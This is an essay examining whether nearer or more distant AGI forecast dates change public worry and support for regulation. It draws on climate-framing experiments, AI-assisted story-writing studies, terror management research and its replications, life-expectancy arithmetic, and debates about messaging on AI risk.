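Climate change is the best-tested parallel to AGI, because scientists put dates on it and campaigners have spent years trying to make it feel closer. In 2013, researchers led by the University of Hawaii at Manoa published the climate equivalent of an AGI timeline, a set of years, called "departure dates", after which the climate will be unlike anything in the recorded past. *Here and now, there and then* (Rickard, Yang and Schuldt, 2016) tested whether a closer departure date would increase support for climate policy.

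Rickard and her colleagues recruited participants in the United States and Singapore and presented climate change as near or far in both place and time. The departure date was 2020, 2047 or 2066, which were 4, 31 and 50 years away when the paper came out. The University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions* explains that the researchers were looking for a threshold, a date that would increase support the most. Rickard acknowledged there that 2020 "may seem the most compelling" because it was so close.

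The effects of place and time depended on people's politics and where they lived, and nearer dates did not consistently work better. The abstract of *Here and now, there and then* (2016) reports some of the largest effects on policy support among American conservatives, compared with American liberals and participants in Singapore. For these conservatives, Rickard and colleagues write, "spatial proximity and temporal distance mattered". This probably means they were more supportive when the change was close to home but further in the future.

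If that reading is right, the experiment clearly shows that a later date persuaded some people better. This fits construal level theory, since the costs of a policy for 2066 seem vague. Simpler explanations also fit. For example, conservatives may have found 2020 hard to believe, or thought four years was too short for any policy to help. Liberals may have changed less because many of them already supported climate policy.

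The result is tentative because an experiment with three dates, near and far places, two countries and a range of political views allows many comparisons, and a few will look striking by chance. It still suggests that an experiment on AGI should check whether a near date makes some Americans more supportive of regulation and others less, since an average would hide both effects.

Some other attempts to make climate change feel closer raised support for action, some reduced it, and some had no effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the effects of earlier experiments on attitudes and behaviour as inconsistent. Menon and Zhang place their own null result among these mixed findings. In the abstract reproduced by UC Merced, they write that making people feel closer to a risk "does not necessarily increase support" for policies against it.

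One possible reason is that many people didn't think climate change was distant in the first place. People who advised making it feel closer assumed that the public associated it with polar bears and the year 2100. But polls generally find that most people think the climate is already changing, and many say it already affects where they live. They learn nothing new from a message that climate change is happening here and now.

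The same could be true of AGI, since many Americans already expect expert-level AI very soon. They may still feel that AGI is remote from their own lives, but an earlier date would do little to change that.

### A delayed appointment and a satellite attack

Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to reduce that kind of distance with a program called the As-If Machine. The user fills in a form about her circumstances. A language model then writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts her life, predicts how it would affect her, and works out a plot. She continues the story herself, and whenever she pauses, the program suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

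Participants accepted only about one in six of the AI's 23,496 suggestions. Early users had disliked being told what they felt, so Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed the AI not to do this. It mostly contributed physical details, such as streets and kitchens, while participants contributed the thoughts and emotions.

The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Another group read an existing story, written to encourage support for science, about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

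The second experiment, with 894 participants, was about protecting satellites from cyberattacks. Some people wrote for about seven minutes about an attack that disrupted their daily lives, others read a scenario from a NATO workshop about the everyday consequences of such an attack, and the rest wrote about the same unrelated topics as before.

The table shows how much the personal stories raised felt closeness and policy support compared with each of the alternatives, in SDs.

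| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The average person who wrote a story about satellites felt closer to the issue than about 65% of those who read the expert text, an effect of 0.38 SDs. For policy support, the equivalent figures are about 71% for satellites and 56% for science funding. The effect of 0.10 on support for science funding could easily be due to chance.

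The issue came to feel closer mainly to people who would otherwise have felt it had very little to do with them. Participants who disliked AI responded about as strongly as those who liked it. But everyone answered the questions right after writing or reading, so the experiments can't show whether the feeling lasted until the next day. The participants were also volunteers from an online research platform, and they are probably more comfortable writing with an AI than most people.

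Ashkinaze and colleagues think policy support rose more for satellites than for science funding because fewer people had firm opinions about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in support for science funding (3.9%, versus 0.7% for satellites) among participants who didn't write a personal story about the topic. In the science experiment, support was 0.32 standard deviations higher with the story than with the expert text among people who knew little about the topic, but there was almost no difference among the rest.

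How settled people's opinions were is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but the two experiments also measured support differently. The science experiment had only two questions. One asked how large a share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The other asked how much American science had benefited the participant personally over the past decade, which isn't really about policy. Someone who had just imagined the health system failing her might well have given a low answer. The satellite experiment had seven questions, covering the importance of the issue, spending and willingness to vote against politicians who cut it. These differences may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since support rose by 0.51 standard deviations on the satellite questions about spending alone.

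If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right, AI may be like science funding in some respects and satellites in others. Americans have argued about basic income and the size of government for years, which may partly explain why Menon and Zhang's texts didn't change support for it. Fewer people will have a settled view on whether AI companies should have to report a model that escapes its test environment, so a vivid story about such an escape might change more minds. This is a guess, because the As-If Machine experiments didn't cover AI risk. They also didn't vary the date, so they show the effect of making a risk feel closer to a person's own life, which may differ from the effect of making it feel closer in time.

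### Feeling close to a threat and wanting a policy

In both experiments, people who felt closer to the issue also supported the policy more, but the results for science funding don't fit the idea that closeness produced the support. Each extra SD of closeness went with 0.41 SDs of extra support. People who wrote about the delayed appointment felt 0.80 SDs closer to the issue than people who wrote about a celebrity or coloured sounds, so if closeness caused the support, they should have been about 0.33 SDs more supportive. They were only 0.10 SDs more supportive, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.24.

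Supporting a policy probably also makes the issue feel closer. Someone who already favours science funding, for example, will find it easier to see how it matters to her. If so, a strong survey correlation between feeling close to AGI and wanting to regulate it will overstate how much support campaigners could gain by making AGI feel closer. The story may also have reduced support in some other way, partly cancelling out the gain from closeness.

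With satellites, the discrepancy was in the other direction. Each SD of closeness went with 0.62 SDs of support, so the extra 0.38 SDs of closeness over the expert text should have added about 0.24 SDs of support. The actual gain was 0.54, more than twice as much. Something else must have contributed, and participants' comments suggest that it was partly learning. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked what had worked well, about a third of the useful answers were about discovering how much of daily life relies on satellites, including card payments. One person realised that "a lot of what I use works on these systems". The expert text also described everyday consequences, but people who wrote their own story had to work out which ones applied to them.

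Knowing that you depend on satellites is a direct reason to want them protected. Feeling close to a threat is a weaker reason, because you can feel close to it without knowing which policy would help. Some participants noticed this. About 13% of the complaints about the science story came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a political issue. About 17% of the complaints about the satellite story were that it described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security could have prevented it.

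Many people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups saw losing their job to AI as their own problem to solve, and people who see it this way may react similarly. A more vivid story about job loss might lead them to take an evening class without changing how they vote. Whether fear leads people to act at all also depends on whether they believe anything can be done.

Detail can also make a story less believable. In the science story, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and criticism. Some people thought no one would wait that long for cancer treatment, and others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the biggest complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Support for satellite security still rose strongly. But most people have been to a doctor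 and paid by card, whereas nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, so a detailed description of it gives sceptical readers many more claims to reject.

Support for a policy also depends on whether people trust whoever would carry it out. In *Why Citizens Support (or Resist) Climate Policy*, Clerici, Trantidis and colleagues (2026) studied how trust in institutions, psychological distance and concern for equality affect views of climate policy. In an experiment with 2,000 people in Italy, they found that trust influenced which policies people preferred. A person who doesn't trust her government to regulate AI competently may feel that AGI is very close and still oppose giving the government more power over it. Making the danger feel closer could even strengthen her opposition if she thinks a hurried law would be worse than none.

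For a campaigner who wants a particular law, the most useful part of a story may be how that law would have changed events, which the As-If Machine's participants said was missing. A story about an AI system that shuts down a town's hospital could show what the law would have required a year earlier, who would have checked, and how the day would have gone differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test such a story, so it's unclear how much more support it would win, but it would at least give people who feel close to the threat a reason to favour that law over another.

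## Does it matter whether people expect to be alive when AGI arrives?

Whether people expect to be alive when AGI arrives should matter a great deal to those who think mainly of their own lives. If AGI might kill everyone, they could be among the victims in 2030, whereas nearly all the victims in 2126 would be people who haven't been born yet. But there is little evidence that people react this way. The best-known psychological theory about thoughts of death can predict either alarm or denial, and a large replication project failed to find one of its main effects. Many people also hope that AI will save lives, which could make a near date welcome.

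### The odds of being there

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives how many of every 100,000 Americans born would reach each age if death rates stayed at their 2024 levels. Someone who is 50 in 2026 will be 84 in 2060. Of the 93,763 people who reach 50, 47,121 also reach 84, so the chance of living to 2060 is 50.3%.

The same figures show how much life a person would lose, on average, if AGI killed everyone in a given year. The people who reach 84 live a total of 339,269 more years, which is 3.6 years for each person who reached 50.

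| Age in 2026 | Alive in 2030 | Alive in 2060 | Alive in 2126 | Years lost if everyone dies in 2030 | Years lost if everyone dies in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.4% | 86.9% | 0% | 46.3 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 50.3% | 0% | 28.0 | 3.6 |
| 70 | 92.1% | Under 1% | 0% | 12.1 | Under 0.1 |

Today's 70-year-olds would be 104 in 2060. The table by Arias and colleagues stops at age 100, which only 2.7% of 70-year-olds reach. By 2126, even today's 30-year-olds would be 130, eight years older than the oldest person on record. A baby born in 2026 has a 2.1% chance of living to 2126.

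Ordinary discounting makes a harm count for a little less with each year of delay, but never reduces its weight to zero. A person's own stake in the harm does fall to zero once she would be dead anyway, so delaying extinction from 2126 to 2200 doesn't change the personal stake of any adult alive today. A delay from 2030 to 2060 removes almost all of a 70-year-old's stake but leaves a 30-year-old with more than a third of hers.

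For the 50-year-old, the same move cuts the loss by 87%, because she has fewer years left to lose. A discount rate of about 7% a year would have the same effect, though this calculation assumes no impatience. For the 30-year-old, the equivalent rate is about 3%. So two people who care equally about the future could react quite differently to the same pair of dates because one is twenty years older.

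These are averages, and they assume that medicine stops improving. A 50-year-old man has only a 44% chance of living to 2060, while a healthy non-smoker of either sex has a better chance than the table shows. Few people calculate these odds, but most probably have a rough idea of whether they will be alive in 2060, and nearly everyone knows they won't be alive in 2126.

### "You and everyone you know"

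The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people who warn about AI should appeal directly to this personal stake. He wrote *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He complained that they often introduced the danger by asking listeners to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as about themselves. He preferred to tell anyone under about 50 that "unaligned AI" (AI whose goals conflict with ours) "might kill you and everyone you know".

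Alexander relied on Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which at the time put the chance of transformative AI by 2052 at 50%. His cut-off was about right, since at 2024 death rates an American who was 54 in 2022 has roughly an even chance of being alive in 2052.

Alexander favors the personal message because it requires no disputed philosophy. A listener doesn't have to decide what she owes to people thousands of years from now, and if she objects, she will probably object to the claim that matters most, that there is a high chance of everyone dying soon. He also thinks caring about the far future rarely changes what anyone should do. By his estimate, reducing the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million is worth 7,000 lives even if only people alive today count, and saving that many through the most effective charities would cost about $30 million.

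The philosopher William MacAskill, who was then promoting a book on the long-term future, wasn't convinced that the personal message works better. He replied that the educated public had reacted about equally well to existential risk and to longtermism in message tests by Rethink Priorities. One of the most popular messages was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". When people rated how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last.

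Another reader pointed out that two of the three most popular messages stressed danger more than the long term, so the tests may support Alexander as much as MacAskill. The tests also included no message specifically about AI, and they didn't vary whether the audience would live to see the danger.

A psychology professor who joined the discussion agreed with Alexander that the threat of death gets more attention. But he had a "hunch" that many people would respond better to a hopeful vision of the long-term future. He thought that without such a vision, people who already accept the danger can become fatalistic or burn out. He added that someone who firmly believes in heaven may not personally find extinction very frightening. He presented all this as hypotheses to test.

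A reader who often talked to newcomers found it much easier to interest them in the long-term future than to persuade them that AI might kill them personally. This may be a bigger problem. The personal message has more force if people believe it, but it is a stranger claim.

If Alexander is right, young people should be more concerned about existential risk, because they have the most years to lose. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests, existential risk ranked last of six themes overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This is only a rough check, because young people may also have heard more about AI risk or have fewer competing worries, such as mortgages and health care.

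### Two ways to react to a reminder of death

Terror management theory is psychologists' main attempt to explain how thoughts of death affect people's attitudes. According to the theory, people are unusual among animals in knowing that they will die, and they control the resulting fear by believing in something that gives their lives meaning and will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation.

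Researchers test this by inducing mortality salience, a state in which a person has her own death in mind. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which participants write about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses, and about what will happen to them as they die and afterwards. A control group writes about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain.

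According to *News About Terrorism and Attitudes Toward Countries*, in the theory's current version people defend themselves against the thought of death in two stages. They first push the thought out of their minds. Once they are no longer conscious of it, they hold more tightly to their worldview and self-esteem, for example by becoming more patriotic or harsher towards people who break the rules.

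A near date for AGI should remind people of death if they associate AGI with extinction. Two opposite predictions follow. The first comes from the theory's starting point, an instinct for self-preservation. People who learn that something could kill them within four years should be alarmed and want protection from it, and they should certainly be more alarmed than people who hear a date after they expect to die.

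The quickest way for a reader to stop thinking about AGI killing her in 2030 is to decide that the forecast is nonsense. She might tell herself that AI companies always exaggerate, or that the idea comes from films. She has no need to dismiss a forecast for 2126, because she doesn't expect to be alive then. She can consider it calmly, and might even take it more seriously than the near one.

The later stage, in which people defend their worldview, makes the outcome even harder to predict. An engineer who takes pride in technological progress might become more enthusiastic about AI after a reminder of death, while someone who believes that humans have a special place in creation might become more hostile to it. A near date could then increase disagreement between the two without changing the average opinion.

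A theory that can explain alarm, denial and no change on average is hard to refute with any single survey. To test it, researchers need to measure whether people believe a forecast as well as how much it worries them. If thinking about death leads to denial, people who have just written about death should find a near forecast less believable than people who have written about dental pain, and the writing should make much less difference to how they judge a forecast for 2126. If it leads to alarm, writing about death should raise their worry and should not lower their belief in the near forecast.

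### What happened when other laboratories tried it

The theory needs to work in the situations it was designed for before anyone applies it to AGI. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated a 1994 experiment in which American students read one essay praising the United States and one criticising it. In the original, students who had written about their own death favoured the patriotic author more strongly than the control group did.

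The replication found almost no effect: 0.07 standard deviations across 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17. Burke and colleagues' 2010 review of the published experiments had put the typical effect at 0.82. The final version of the study, which covers 17 laboratories and 1,550 people after exclusions, also failed to replicate the effect. Some of the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers, but they didn't find the effect either.

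Defenders of the theory dispute which laboratories and participants the analysis should have included. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the data under many combinations of these choices, and most of the analyses still gave evidence against the effect. In 2023, *Not so terrifying after all?* reported another set of failed replications, even though its introduction calls nearly forty years of supporting evidence "compelling and robust".

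The wider literature can be partly defended. It includes hundreds of experiments, by researchers who don't all like the theory. One psychologist who has argued with its supporters for more than thirty years reports that his laboratory has found effects of death reminders over a dozen times. In *Many Labs 4*, a 2019 Center for Open Science post about the project, the lead researcher allowed that reminders of death might strengthen people's worldviews only in certain political climates or around catastrophic events such as terrorist attacks. If so, the effect might also appear during a public debate about extinction. But the lead researcher also wanted a convincing demonstration of the basic effect before anyone relied on it, which seems sensible.

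The idea that people can be made to think about death has held up better. Rife and colleagues tested it in 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with about 3,400 participants after exclusions. Participants wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and some then completed word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. The effect was stronger when they did the word task immediately than when they first read a short, unrelated news article and answered questions about it.

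Many supporters of the theory had expected thoughts of death to become more accessible after a delay, once people stopped suppressing them. If reading a hotel article for a few minutes weakens the effect, a headline about AGI in 2030 may make readers think about dying only until they scroll to the next story. Rife and colleagues didn't test whether the reminders changed anyone's worldview or opinions, so their positive result doesn't overturn the failed replication in Many Labs 4.

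Little research connects any of this to AI. Koschate, Potter and colleagues found that very humanlike robots make thoughts of death more accessible, and that this makes the robots seem eerie. Giving a robot displays of emotion reduced both effects. In their preliminary test of 95 people, some humanoid robots didn't bring death to mind at all, so the effect may be limited to machines that look almost alive. It may therefore not extend to chatbots or AGI forecasts, which don't look human.

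*The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety* (Ermut, 2024), a master's thesis from Turkey, found no significant relationship between people's attitudes to AI and their existential anxieties, which include anxiety about death. This is mild evidence against the idea that fear of death shapes how people see AI. But the result is correlational and comes from one survey, and people's attitudes to today's AI may differ from their attitudes to AGI. Nobody seems to have reminded people of death, given them a date for AGI and then measured what they believed or wanted.

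### When the danger comes after one's own death

Terror management theory gives one reason why people might care about AGI arriving in 2126, even if they expect to be dead by then. *Mortality Salience Effects on the Life Expectancy Estimates of Older Adults* distinguishes literal immortality, such as an afterlife, from the symbolic kind that comes from achievements or having a park named after one's family. Human extinction would destroy symbolic immortality because nobody would be left to remember the dead. People who take comfort in leaving something behind therefore have a stake in whether AGI would cause extinction, even in 2126.

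Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues (2012), in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, tested whether thinking about death strengthens people's desire to have a lasting effect on others. Participants normally allocated less to people in the future than to people in the present, but after a reminder of death they did the reverse. Wade-Benzoni and colleagues concluded that the reminder had strengthened this desire enough to overcome the usual preference for the present.

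This would contradict the simple view that people care less about AGI if they expect to die before it arrives. Telling a 60-year-old that AGI will arrive long after her death removes her personal stake, but it also reminds her that she will die, which might make her care more about the people alive then. The result is tentative, because it comes from a line of research on death reminders that has fared badly in large replications, and because giving away money is different from supporting rules for AI companies.

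Children extend people's concern beyond their own lifetimes. A 40-year-old has almost no chance of living to 2100, but at 2024 death rates her newborn child has a 72% chance. So a parent may not start to see AGI as a problem for strangers until a date closer to 2100 than to 2070. This may be part of why messages about children and grandchildren did well in the tests MacAskill described. An experiment on lifetimes and AGI dates should therefore ask participants whether they have children, because a childless 70-year-old and a 70-year-old grandmother might react very differently to a date of 2060.

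### Hoping that AGI comes in time

Some people hope AGI will lengthen their lives rather than end them early. If it could cure cancer or slow ageing, people would want to be alive when it arrived, so 2030 would be much better news than 2060.

In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette polled Americans for the Future of Life Institute about possible reasons for building expert-level and superhuman AI. For superhuman AI, 58% considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason and 22% a bad one. For expert-level AI, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason and 8% a bad one. People were somewhat warier of superhuman AI in general, but this probably explains little of the gap, because support for "competing with other countries" was almost identical, at 60% for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI. A more likely explanation is that many people want cures but feel uneasy about abolishing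 death.

Despite the hope of ending death, only 16% of respondents wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible. 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it, so at least 24% must have considered the end of death a good reason to build it and the risk of extinction a good reason not to. The poll didn't ask whether respondents expected to live long enough to benefit.

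MacAskill raised this hope as an objection to Alexander. He worried that if campaigners persuaded people that AI was hugely important but gave them no reason to care about future generations, some would notice how much they personally stood to gain. They might decide that the danger was small compared with the chance of blissful digital immortality, and want AI to go faster.

An invented example shows how strongly a person's preferred date could depend on age. Suppose AGI gives 30 extra years of life to everyone who is alive when it arrives, unless it kills them all. It can arrive in 2030 with some risk of extinction, or in 2060 with none. Waiting until 2060 lowers a 50-year-old's chance of being alive when AGI arrives from 98% to 50%, so she loses an average of 14.4 extra years. If AGI arrives in 2030 and kills everyone, she loses the extra years and the rest of her natural life, 57.5 years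 in total. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should prefer 2030 as long as the risk of extinction is below 14.4 ÷ 57.5, or 25%. The same calculation gives about 5% for a 30-year-old and 69% for a 70-year-old.

If people thought this way, the old would be the most impatient for superhuman AI, but the poll suggests the opposite. Those who wanted development to go ahead under current conditions skewed young (39% were aged 18 to 34), and those who opposed it skewed old (45% were 55 or over). Older people may doubt that a cure for ageing would arrive in time for them, they may be thinking of their grandchildren, or they may just like new technology less. Whatever the reason, selfish hope doesn't seem to be the main influence on their views.

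An experiment on dates could still give unclear results if a near date frightens some readers and encourages others who hope AGI will arrive in time to save them.

### Do people put AGI within their own lifetimes?

Hope might also affect the dates people predict. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers. She found that each expected the breakthrough at about the time he would turn 70. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, later named the pattern after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The Maes-Garreau claim is that people who look forward to a transforming technology tend to predict that it will arrive just in time for them to benefit.

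*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive shortly before they die. It compared 95 predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. However, more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing.

The habit of predicting AGI in twenty years could easily look like the Maes-Garreau pattern, in which people predict it will arrive within their own lifetimes. A 50-year-old who says "in twenty years" has predicted AGI for when she is 70, whether she hopes to live to see it or chose the number because it sounded neither too bold nor too dull. The dates people now predict make the pattern even harder to test, because nearly every adult forecaster can expect to be alive in 2030 and doesn't need to bend a forecast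 for that year to include herself.

Members of the public might do the same as Maes's colleagues. If so, older people should give earlier dates, because they have fewer years left to live. Fors Connolly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between age and the expected wait among the roughly 320 Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence at all. Older respondents tended to expect it sooner, but age accounted for less than 4% of the variation in answers.

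Differences in self-rated knowledge of AI may explain part of even this weak link. Older Swedes rated their knowledge lower, and people who gave lower ratings tended to expect superintelligence sooner. Controlling for these ratings weakens the correlation to roughly −0.15.

The rest of the survey makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation. Hardly anyone can be hoping for a superintelligence that humans can't control. The next strongest correlation was between age and the expected wait for mass unemployment (−0.13), which people also dread. The correlations were weaker and not statistically significant for medical breakthroughs (−0.07), which older people have the most reason to want soon, and for a better standard of living (−0.04).

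## Why might a near date be less convincing than a distant one?

To believe that AI will take millions of jobs within two years, a person has to accept that her world is about to change very fast, though little in her daily life suggests it. She can accept a date of 2060 without expecting anything unusual soon. Menon and Zhang suggested this might be why only the text naming 2060, out of the three they used, raised worry by itself. But according to UC Merced, they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. The explanation also fits their results less well than it first seems to.

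### Belief multiplied by weight

In a simple model, a distant date could cause more worry than a near one. Suppose a person's worry equals her belief in the forecast, as a percentage, multiplied by the weight she gives to a harm at that delay. The weights below come from the hyperbolic formula with k at 0.1 and delays counted from spring 2024, when the experiment took place. The levels of belief are invented.

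| Date in the text | Delay | Belief | Weight | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 years | 10% | 0.833 | 8.3 |
| 2030 | 6 years | 20% | 0.625 | 12.5 |
| 2060 | 36 years | 65% | 0.217 | 14.1 |

This person discounts job losses in 2060 by almost four-fifths, but they still worry her most because she finds that forecast much easier to believe. The 2060 forecast worries her more than the 2026 one whenever she thinks it more than 3.8 times as likely. If she gave the 2026 forecast more than a 26% chance, it would worry her more even if she were certain about 2060. The order also depends on how she discounts. At a constant 5% a year, the three scores would be 9.0, 14.8 and 10.7, so 2030 would worry her most.

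The model estimates how worried someone is, though, while an experiment measures how much a text changes that worry. Someone who already thought AI would probably take these jobs by 2060 learns little from reading that forecast. Suppose the 2060 text would raise her belief from 60% to 65%, and the 2026 text would raise it from 3% to 10%. The 2060 text would then add about 1.1 points of worry and the 2026 text 5.8, although she would still find the 2026 forecast far less believable. To add more worry than the 2026 text, the 2060 text would have to shift her belief nearly four times as far. Menon and Zhang's participants barely changed their estimates of when automation would come, whichever date they read, so there is no sign of a shift that large.

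It also isn't clear that 2026 struck most Americans as absurd. In 2023, the median forecast among those who expected AGI at all was two years, which *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes as surprisingly short. These people had little reason to find 2026 too early. Anyone who believes, as most Swedes do, that AI will never do every job would probably reject all three dates. The credibility explanation works best for people who expect AI to take jobs one day but not soon. Nobody knows how many of Menon and Zhang's participants held that view.

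### Worry about the wrong decade

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 text caused more worry about job loss within the next decade than the 2026 text did. The model can't explain this. That decade ended in 2034, so even someone who fully believed the 2060 forecast should have felt fairly safe until then.

People may have judged the whole message, not just its date. A reader who thinks 2026 is ridiculous may dismiss the rest of the text, including the claim that AI could replace nurses and legal clerks. A reader who finds 2060 reasonable may accept that claim, perhaps for the first time, and start to wonder about her own job. She may also reason that if AI can replace most of these workers by 2060, it will replace some of them much earlier. Either way, the 2060 text would have raised worry by making automation in general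 more credible.

Chance could also have produced the result. If none of the texts had any effect, three tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result up to 14% of the time. The pooled result suggests that the texts did have some effect, though. If all three raised worry equally, by 0.10 standard deviations, each would have had about a 42% chance of reaching significance in an experiment of this size. Exactly one would have done so roughly a quarter of the time, and it would have been the 2060 text as often as either of the others. ScienceBlog doesn't mention whether the difference between the 2060 and 2026 texts was itself significant.

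Chance is probably the best single explanation, because it needs no special assumptions and also accounts for the puzzle about the next decade. But a modest forecast could plausibly make the whole message more credible. Researchers could easily test this by asking participants how likely they think the forecast is and whether they believe AI could do the jobs at all.

An earlier experiment avoided the issue of credibility because nobody in it read a forecast. In its 2018 survey, GovAI asked Americans whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. It asked some people about the next 10 years, others about the next 20 or 50, and the rest without giving a time frame. GovAI's *Trend across time* found no significant differences between the groups, so disbelief can't be the only reason that dates have so little effect.

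GovAI found this puzzling because it seemed natural for people to be more pessimistic about longer periods. It suggested that people might expect disruption over the next ten years and then a recovery as institutions adapt. That would make a distant date reassuring, which is the opposite of what happened with the 2060 text. Another possibility is that many people answer questions about AI and jobs without paying much attention to the time period. About a quarter of each group said they didn't know.

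### The same workplace as yesterday

People have good reason to expect next year to resemble this one, because it usually does. As ScienceBlog points out, someone who hears that her job could vanish almost immediately can look around and see "the same workplace you've always known". She can doubt the prediction without knowing anything about machine learning. For AI to replace nurses by 2026, hospitals would have had to buy the machines, regulators to approve them and patients to accept them, all within two years.

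People who doubted that text were right. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd looked back at 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found no large effects on employment or economic output so far, as most forecasters had expected. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without taking the jobs themselves. An office worker could see this as an ordinary year with some new software.

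People's existing expectations also affect how they respond to new information. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022), a study of Americans and Germans, found that most people saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Giving people scientific information about the likely effects reduced their concerns, though the response depended on their earlier beliefs about the future. A date of 2030 could similarly alarm one reader, bore another who already expected it, and lead a third to dismiss the forecast.

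Many people also remember predictions that failed. In a famous recent example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who later won a Nobel Prize, said in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five or ten years (Sina, *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*, 2026). The ten years have now passed, and demand for radiologists is growing. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A student who gave up on radiology in 2016 because of Hinton's prediction would have missed a well-paid career.

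Commentators sometimes read too much into this failure. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) compares the prediction with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists mainly operate the scanners, while Hinton meant the doctors who interpret the images. His forecast about the technology was also much better than his career advice. The Sina report is mainly about a general-purpose medical imaging system from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just appeared in the journal *Science*. Hinton's main mistake was assuming that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read scans well. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks most jobs are reasonably safe unless AI makes the leap to something like AGI, so even he doesn't treat the radiologists as evidence about what AGI would do.

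The public record of failed predictions is also biased against near dates, because a forecast for 2060 can't fail until 2060. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 he had been proved wrong. If he had said a hundred years, he would still have until 2065. People who have watched several near dates pass may conclude that distant dates are more reliable, even though nobody has been able to check them yet.

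### Warnings that came to nothing

Weather forecasters have long had to consider how much failed warnings damage trust, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the United States with higher and lower false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, probably because fewer people took shelter.

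Surveys are more encouraging. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that they tended to think tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. Their impressions of how often false alarms occurred didn't correlate with the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate didn't predict whether they would take protective action. The casualty figures probably deserve more weight, since they reflect what people did in a real storm rather than what they told a researcher. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there.

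False alarms about AGI could easily do more harm than false alarms about tornadoes. Everyone knows tornadoes are real, and sheltering from one takes less than an hour, so it's sensible to respond even if most warnings are false. Nobody has experienced AGI, and preparing for it might mean changing careers or supporting a costly law. But tornado warnings come from one national agency, while predicted dates for AGI come from dozens of people who disagree with each other. A careful listener could stop trusting one forecaster without dismissing the rest, though many people probably don't keep track of who made which prediction.

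The classic study of a failed date examined believers, not the general public. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted a great flood in December 1954 and said flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither arrived, the group believed more firmly than before and began to look for converts. Generations of psychology students have learned from it that a failed prophecy can strengthen faith.

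The story now looks largely false. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the group had been seeking converts well before the date. After the date passed, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the people they were studying. They invented psychic messages, and one of them posed as a spiritual authority. Even if the book had been accurate, it would have been a poor guide to ordinary behavior, since the researchers were a large part of the group's social world.

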